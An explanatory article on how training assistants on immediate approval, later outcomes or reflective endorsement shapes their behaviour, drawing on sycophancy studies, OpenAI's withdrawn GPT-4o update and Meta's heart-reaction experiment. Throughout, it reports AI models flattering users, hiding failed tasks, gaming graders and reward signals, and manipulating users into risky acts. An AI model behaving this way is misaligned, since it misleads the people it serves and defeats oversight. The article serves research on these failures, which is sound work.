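# What AI assistants learn when trained on immediate approval, later outcomes or reflective endorsement

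## What are the three reward standards, and how does a reward shape an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A company first trains the model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. This model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training turns it into an assistant. Much of that training consists of giving the model's replies a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of replies more common.

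A developer has to choose whether the reward measures how people rate a reply on the spot, what happens to the user afterwards, or whether the user, informed and on reflection, stands by the help. The choice hardly matters for a good deal of everyday work. A reply that repairs a spreadsheet formula pleases the user, solves the problem and still looks good a month later. But with advice, bad news and risky plans, the reply that people enjoy reading may differ from the one that improves a measured result, and both may differ from the one they would later want to have received.

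### The training loop

The scoring stage usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company then gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

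Training samples far more replies than people could read, so developers usually have people judge a limited number and train a second model on those judgements. This reward model "automatically predicts which answers people prefer over others" (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026), and its scores take the place of human ratings. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual mathematical assumption that the odds of a person choosing one reply over another depend on the difference between their scores. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring reply more likely to be chosen.

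The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a reply, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible reply, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$. The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies that the new model writes, and it equals zero when the two models match. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for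 moving away from the starting model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the model can drift into writing poor or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly.

The objective has an exact solution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the starting model "tilted" toward high-reward replies:

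$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if one reply scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. A reply with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero. The penalty depends only on how unusual a reply was for the starting model, not on whether it was good, so if that model already flatters people fairly often, amplifying the flattery incurs little penalty.

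### What "incentive" means here

A model has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They distinguish incentive from intent, which they say requires something like reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. They add that a system may not act on an incentive, since training may be too short or the data too limited.

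*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three states of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learning procedure would pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way. Most arguments about reward standards establish that an incentive is present, but establishing that a system pursues it requires experiments or deployments.

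Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the mathematics of training does not imply that a trained model will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If those computations were about putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the tendency to tidy rubbish, and the model need not think about reward at all. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that mostly care about other things. He noted that he had not analysed models that are pre-trained first, as assistants are.

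More recent evidence shows that some models do target the evaluation, at least under conditions built to provoke it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports on two training snapshots from the lineage of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, the snapshots reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. It is still unclear whether they value the score for its own sake or have only learned that attending to graders is useful. The answer matters less to the argument about standards than one might expect, because if flattery earns more reward than candour, training reinforces flattery whether or not the model thinks about reward.

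### The three standards

The standards differ in when the judgement falls, who makes it and what that person knows.

| Standard | When | Who judges | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | During or right after the conversation | The user, or an annotator paid to rate replies | The reply and the impression it makes, before its consequences are known |
| Downstream outcome | Days, months or years later | The designer of the measure, in advance and for everyone | A measured result, such as money saved, symptoms or task success |
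| Reflective endorsement | Later, with the relevant facts in hand | The user | What the reply left out, what came of it, and whether this was the help the user wanted |

Immediate approval is easy to collect in large amounts, because users can rate any conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI suspects that a reward based on these ratings helped make a ChatGPT update sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025.

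A reward based on a downstream outcome doesn't depend on a rater's first impression, or on a rater at all. Someone chooses the measure beforehand, such as savings or symptom scores, and nobody asks the user whether that result was what they wanted.

Under reflective endorsement, the user is again the judge, but is better informed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its Claude models to behave, includes a similar aim. Under that document, a user's reliance on the assistant is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. The document also lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing as separate things to attend to, which implies that they can conflict. To turn the aim of endorsement into a reward, a developer would need users' actual verdicts or a good prediction of them.

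A later judgement is not necessarily a reflective one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she approves of a result that would have horrified her earlier self. Timing alone cannot settle which Alice should judge the assistant, and definitions of endorsement differ on the question.

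### Proxies, and four ways to raise a score

All three signals are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what matters. In RLHF, the reward model stands in for the raters, the raters' clicks stand in for their considered opinion, and that opinion stands in for whether the reply helped.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Among ordinary replies, more helpful ones tend to score higher, so the score looks trustworthy. Training then favors the replies with the very highest scores, which include both the most helpful replies and those whose scores most exaggerate their value. Reward hacking means raising the reward without serving the purpose it was meant to measure.

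A reply can raise its score in four ways. The first is by solving the user's problem, which improves the rating, the result or the later verdict. Rewards work because replies can earn them this way, and nothing below implies that this is rare.

It can also distort what the judge sees. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that fails to install software for a user and redirects the error messages to a place where nobody will read them. The user sees no errors, assumes the installation succeeded and rates it well. Let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the judge would infer from what is visible. When raters see only part of what happened, RLHF pushes up $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the resulting behaviour falls short of the true optimum, it must show "deceptive inflation" (looking better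 than it is), "overjustification" (giving up true value to make a good impression), or both. ChatGPT users also see only part of what happened when they rate answers without seeing the web pages that the model read to write them.

A system can also raise its ratings by changing the judge, even when the judge can see all the facts. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example with numbers, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now rates the first such step at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at +100. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, the second step cancels the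 first loss, and from the third step onward converting him earns more reward than leaving him alone.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between corrupting the information that reaches a reward function and corrupting the function itself. The distinction matters for remedies because more evidence can expose a hidden error message, but it helps much less when a judge has come to like what he once rejected.

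The last route changes which people or problems are counted, without changing the judges or the facts. Krueger and colleagues discuss a recommender whose makers score it on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. In an invented example, a budgeting assistant has 100 users. Over a year, 50 gain $1,000 each and 50 lose $500 each, for an average gain of $250. If a scolding tone drives off half of those who are losing money, the average among the remaining 75 rises to $500, even though no user is better off.

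Krueger and colleagues also found, in simulation, that the training procedure affects whether a system exploits this incentive. In their small test problems, learners trained in the ordinary way mostly did not. When an outer loop periodically replaced the weakest learners with copies of the strongest, the learners often did exploit the incentive, although the performance measure had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same loop produced larger shifts in the user base for the same level of performance.

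### An invented example: savings and a café

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to put $60,000 of savings into opening a café. Reply A praises the plan. Reply B points out the plan's weak figures and helps the user test them before committing. Reply C talks the user out of the plan. Approval and endorsement are scored from 0 to 1, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Immediate approval | Savings after a year | Informed endorsement after a year |
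|---|---|---|---|
| A: praises the plan | **0.90** | $20,000 | 0.30 |
| B: shows the weak figures and helps test them | 0.70 | $45,000 | **0.75** |
| C: talks the user out of it | 0.40 | **$60,000** | 0.45 |

Reply A scores highest on approval, C on savings and B on endorsement. Suppose the starting model gives each reply a third of the time and β is 0.1. By the tilting formula, training on approval raises A's share to 88%. Average approval rises from 0.67 to 0.87, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model is only 0.07. Training on endorsement raises B's share to 94%, and training on savings, rescaled so that $60,000 counts as 1, raises C's to 92%. The three trained models give different advice because they were trained on different rewards, without any instruction to flatter or discourage.

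A's success is the easiest to explain. The user arrives hopeful, enjoys the praise, and rates the reply before the rent comes in. The reply also leaves out the weak figures, so the user doesn't consider them when rating it.

Under reply C, the user really does have the $60,000 at the end of the year, so C's success involves no concealment. But the savings measure counts only money, and the surest way to keep money is to attempt nothing. Any serious trial of the café costs something in the first year, so any reply that leads to a trial scores below one that prevents it. Under reply B, the user has spent $15,000 and found out whether the idea could work, which is what this user cared about. The measure counts the $15,000 as a loss and gives no credit for what the user learned. For a different user who wanted security above all, C might be the best advice and savings a good proxy. A longer horizon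 could also change the ranking if the café turned a profit in its third year, though the measure would still put no value on having tried.

B scores highest on endorsement because the example assumes a user who knows the facts after a year and still cares about what mattered at the start. Without the second assumption, B might not win. If reply C had also persuaded the user that wanting a café was childish, the user might rate C well above 0.45, perhaps above B's 0.75, and a reward for endorsement would then reinforce the persuasion.

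## What does training on immediate approval teach?

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) make the fullest case for rewarding immediate approval. They trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. They object that annotators in ordinary RLHF judge replies by written guidelines, so the model ends up serving the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines. Users have their own goals, and their reactions at least come from the people the replies were for.

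Han and colleagues chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing on it. Hearts are easy to collect and arrive while the conversation is still open. Each one also belongs to a particular reply, which is important for training. If someone's savings grow over a year in which she had 300 conversations with an assistant, nobody can tell which replies helped. It is clearer which reply earned a heart, although Han and colleagues note that the user may be reacting to something earlier in the chat. They also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model.

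Hearts are somewhat associated with what users do later. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot that day. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. A reward model trained on hearts also forecast approval well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

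This is good evidence that hearts measure whether people like a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they measure whether it benefits them. People who were enjoying themselves anyway would both leave hearts and return, and returning is not a benefit in itself. The argument for deferring to users is harder to dismiss. A developer who overrides users' ratings has to rely on someone else's judgement, and an annotator's rulebook can be wrong about what a user needs. When users can judge a reply at once, as with a reworded email or a joke, their immediate reaction may be the best evidence available.

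### How agreement enters the reward

Raters also reward things other than quality, such as agreement. Early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who tested five assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

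To see whether human ratings encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. This suggests that the features captured most of what was predictable about the ratings.

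Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though not always the best. The effect was small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favored truthful replies. These preferences conflict only when a reply cannot be truthful and also agree with the user.

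A small preference in the ratings can still become a large one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user has said something false, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. By the tilting formula from the previous section, training changes the share of agreeing replies from $p$ to $p'$, where

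$$p' - p \;=\; \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agreeing reply scores 0.1 more than every correcting one and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then raises a 30% agreement rate to 54%, but a 1% rate to only 2.7%. The increases differ because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is very small when the starting model almost never endorses the false claim.

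When training pressure is weak (a large $\beta$), the condition reduces to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few high-scoring replies can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.2, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 1. Agreeing replies then average only 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, training lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it raises agreement to 98%, and nearly all of that agreement consists of those charming replies. A developer could check that corrections score better on average and still end up with a sycophantic model.

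In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false claims, and that this bias shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. Sharma and colleagues got more mixed results with the production reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 2. They first used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from an earlier model. Choosing from more replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, namely adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to slant its feedback in favour of texts the user liked.

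They then made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful replies before each conversation. Replies selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic. Selecting with the original reward model had therefore let through some flattery that a slightly different reward would have screened out.

Part of the reason is that raters can't always tell which reply is right. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken belief belonged to an imaginary user, so vanity can't explain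 their errors. They had no internet access, and they picked the false reply because it was well written and they didn't know the answer.

### Flattery about the user's own conduct

Unlike questions about misconceptions, a request for advice about a quarrel with a flatmate often has no right answer, and flattery there means assuring people that they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Qwen family do this. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had put the figure at 50%.

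The average covers three collections of prompts. The first held general advice questions, on which human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The second held 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The third held statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

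The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the poster. The comparison therefore shows how often models depart from a consensus, not how much kinder they are than a typical person. On general advice, the typical model took an explicit side in about 885 of 3,027 replies, and the main figure leaves out the rest. The preprint reports the same pattern with other ways of counting, including ones that keep implicit endorsements.

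Their three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, are more directly relevant to approval as a reward. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a reply in the same style saying the poster was at fault. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions on seven-point scales. One experiment also varied how warm the wording was, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

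In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the ratings of people who got the flattering version relative to those who got the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute, wording varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
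|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. Warmer wording did not significantly change people's willingness to make amends. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair.

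If a company had collected ratings at the end of these conversations and trained on them, it would have rewarded the version that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In the previous section's terms, there was an incentive for flattery. Cheng and colleagues didn't train any models on the ratings, so their experiments don't show a model learning to flatter in response.

The comparison also has no neutral condition. The critical version in the live chat was instructed to condemn whatever the participant had done, so the difference between the groups mixes the effect of flattery with the effect of condemnation. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody had established that participants in the live chat were at fault, so some may have been right to be less willing to apologise. The imagined disputes have less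 of this problem, because strangers had already judged against the poster. All three experiments measured intentions stated minutes later, and nobody followed up to see whether people made peace.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed assistant being trained on user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI later withdrew. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to how ChatGPT remembers its users, and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

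This can happen without anyone aiming for flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count 0.3 times as much as the primary signal, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If they count 0.6 times as much, the flattering reply does, 1.14 to 1.10. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show that giving thumbs ratings more weight can reverse the ranking even when both signals still measure the same things.

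In OpenAI's usual pre-release checks, the automated tests generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small group of users received the new version and the company compared their ratings, their preferences between paired replies and their usage. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

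The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured users' preferences and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just begun to reward those ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers instead used their own sense of how the assistant ought to behave, and they noticed something that the ratings didn't show.

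The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

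In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Training on long-term satisfaction would correct some of the errors of training on immediate approval. The café owner from the previous section would presumably rate the praise lower after a year. But long-term satisfaction would not help Alice, whose assistant talked her out of her own wish to eat well, because she is satisfied with the result and would say so whenever she was asked. The first statement included no method for measuring long-term satisfaction, so it is hard to tell which kind of error it would correct.

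The explanation for the change depends on OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. OpenAI also thought that memory had made the problem worse in some cases. It released no comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment does include such a comparison. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. For all three, the reward also included helpfulness and safety scores, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons.

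Users attach a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers oversampled hearted replies, including 100,000 in a training set of a million. The remaining 900,000 replies counted as zeros, whether the user had disliked them or hadn't reacted. The researchers then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
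| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 (+9.7%) | about 128 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (−4%) | 1.28 (−16%) |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is statistically well supported. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from under 1% to almost 19%. The replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already been leaving them.

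Use of "bye" rose because people tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye at the end of a good conversation. The reward model learned only from the text and the reaction. In its training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message, so it learned to score farewells highly. Training on that score then produced farewells whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, the assistant replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the largest weight answered a string of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

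This is a very pure form of reward hacking, but it probably contributed little to the rise in hearts. The version with the largest weight produced about 2,100 more replies with "bye" per 100,000 than the original. If each of them was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. The more cheerful tone is the obvious candidate for the rest. It is harder to classify as reward hacking, because a lonely user may be glad of a warmer companion and stay glad, in which case the heart reflected a real benefit. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would also have rewarded warmth in replies that contained bad information.

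The fall in helpfulness may have been smaller than it sounds, because reward-model scores have no natural zero and a percentage change in them means little. Under the usual assumption that differences in score determine the odds of a reply being preferred, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the original version over the most heart-driven one about 56% of the time, which is a modest decline. The score also reflects another kind of immediate approval, this time from annotators. The experiment did not measure whether users got worse help with their actual problems.

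Han and colleagues judged the smaller weight a reasonable balance. To deal with the farewells, they suggest, but had not yet tried, optimizing for hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

Neither company's account gives evidence of planned manipulation, such as detecting that a particular user is lonely and exploiting it, or misleading someone over several turns to get a good rating at the end. Researchers have produced manipulative behaviour in simulated training, but an assistant can also raise its average rating by being nicer to everybody, or by saying goodbye too often, without working out anything about the person it is talking to. The two accounts don't rule out planning, however. Meta's team relied on reading samples and on a classifier that measures positive tone, and they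 say this gives too coarse a picture of what had changed. Even without planning, a model can do harm, because if it encourages everyone's impulses it will encourage some very bad ones.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from feedback

The two deployments suggest that adding approval to the reward can make an assistant more flattering, but they don't establish that approval causes most sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. In 2026, two research teams followed openly published models through those stages. A *base model* has had only pre-training. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to imitate example answers, and *preference training* then uses pairs of replies with one marked as better.

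*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for abandoning correct answers under pressure, agreeing with users' opinions, and flattering people who ask for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, on agreement with opinions in the OLMo 3 family. It came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method meant for problems with checkable answers, which followed preference training.

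They also looked at the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers. Adding to the activity along that direction made the model more sycophantic, though only slightly in one of the three model families. They then measured how strongly each training example pushed the activity in that direction. The averages were similar for preference data and fine-tuning data, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning sets.

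These results indicate that the preference stage caused little of the flattery in these models, but they are weaker evidence about whether human approval was its original source. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher on the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour flattery even where the tests showed little effect. A sizable part of the fine-tuning examples also came from leading commercial models, which had been through preference training themselves. Those models could have learned flattery from raters' approval, and the open models could then have picked it up by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this, because the companies keep their training recipes private. As a first check, they scored a collection of human preference data. It ranked below both kinds of training data, which is mild evidence against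 the idea.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families. In one test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Base models already moved towards the suggested answer, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Pre-training alone had taught them to use a claim as evidence and to give it more or less weight depending on its source.

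In the second test, the model answered first and then received an objection that gave no reason. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. The released versions typically dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

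Counting changed answers can hide how much a suggestion influences a model, because the count also depends on how firmly the model held its original answer. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. The *gap* is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap, so a push of 2 can overcome a gap of 1.5 but not a gap of 6. Training after the base stage multiplied the gaps by roughly 2 to 20, so a finished assistant may change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

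The two teams don't fully agree about base models. Yang's team found that they abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, whereas Yao's team found that they mostly kept their answers. Differences in method may explain this. Yang's team used rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to justifications and citations, and had other AI models grade the written replies. Yao's team used a bare objection and took a single letter as the model's answer. Both teams mainly studied small models whose preference training used fixed collections of paired replies, so neither result shows how training on live thumbs or hearts ratings would affect a large assistant.

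A developer who refused to train on user ratings would therefore still have a sycophantic model. Sycophancy that is present before the preference stage also gives a later approval reward more to amplify. Sharma and colleagues pointed out about Claude 2 that if the preference stage had strongly penalised sycophancy, it should have removed much of it. In most of the comparisons by Yang's team, preference training left sycophancy roughly unchanged.

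## Can user feedback teach manipulation as well as flattery?

Unlike flattery, manipulation usually depends on the particular person, because it works by hiding something they would want to know or exploiting a weakness they have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ratings alone could teach manipulation by training chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use among the few users who would reward it. Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows that such feedback can teach manipulation but doesn't measure how often real people would reward such behavior.

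### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model held thousands of new conversations, each opening with a situation that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A second language model put itself in the user's place and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave to each.
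3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. Training made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated model began the next round.

The update method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits product feedback because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, rather than pairs of replies to compare. The researchers had wanted the simulated users to click thumbs up or down directly, but language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. Training the model to imitate the best-rated conversations instead gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

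The model could discover better-rated behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Since safety training had made harmful replies rare, Williams and colleagues did not assume the model would find them. It found them within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

### What the models learned in four settings

| Setting | The simulated user | What training taught |
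|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as gambling, theft or drugs, and wants support for it | Encouraging the act, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claiming success, casting doubt on the trip, or carrying on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online bingo | Leaving out the harms, which made the user more likely to go ahead |
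| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreeing strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. The reply is appalling but still close to flattery, because she had asked for permission and the model gave it. The same is true of the model's answers to the political questions.

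The booking results show plain deception. As with the hidden error message in the first section, users rated a false confirmation well because they couldn't see the failure, and here training taught the model to exploit that. In the published example, the tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made the model more likely to try talking the user out of the purchase.

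The advice setting comes closest to manipulation in the full sense, because the user is still undecided. After the model's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the rest of the conversation was based on that estimate. Users who went ahead had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore got higher ratings by changing what users did, and it learned to do this by omitting the drawbacks.

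The models also behaved the same way on kinds of problems that were not in their training, and one trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

### Why a 2% minority can be enough

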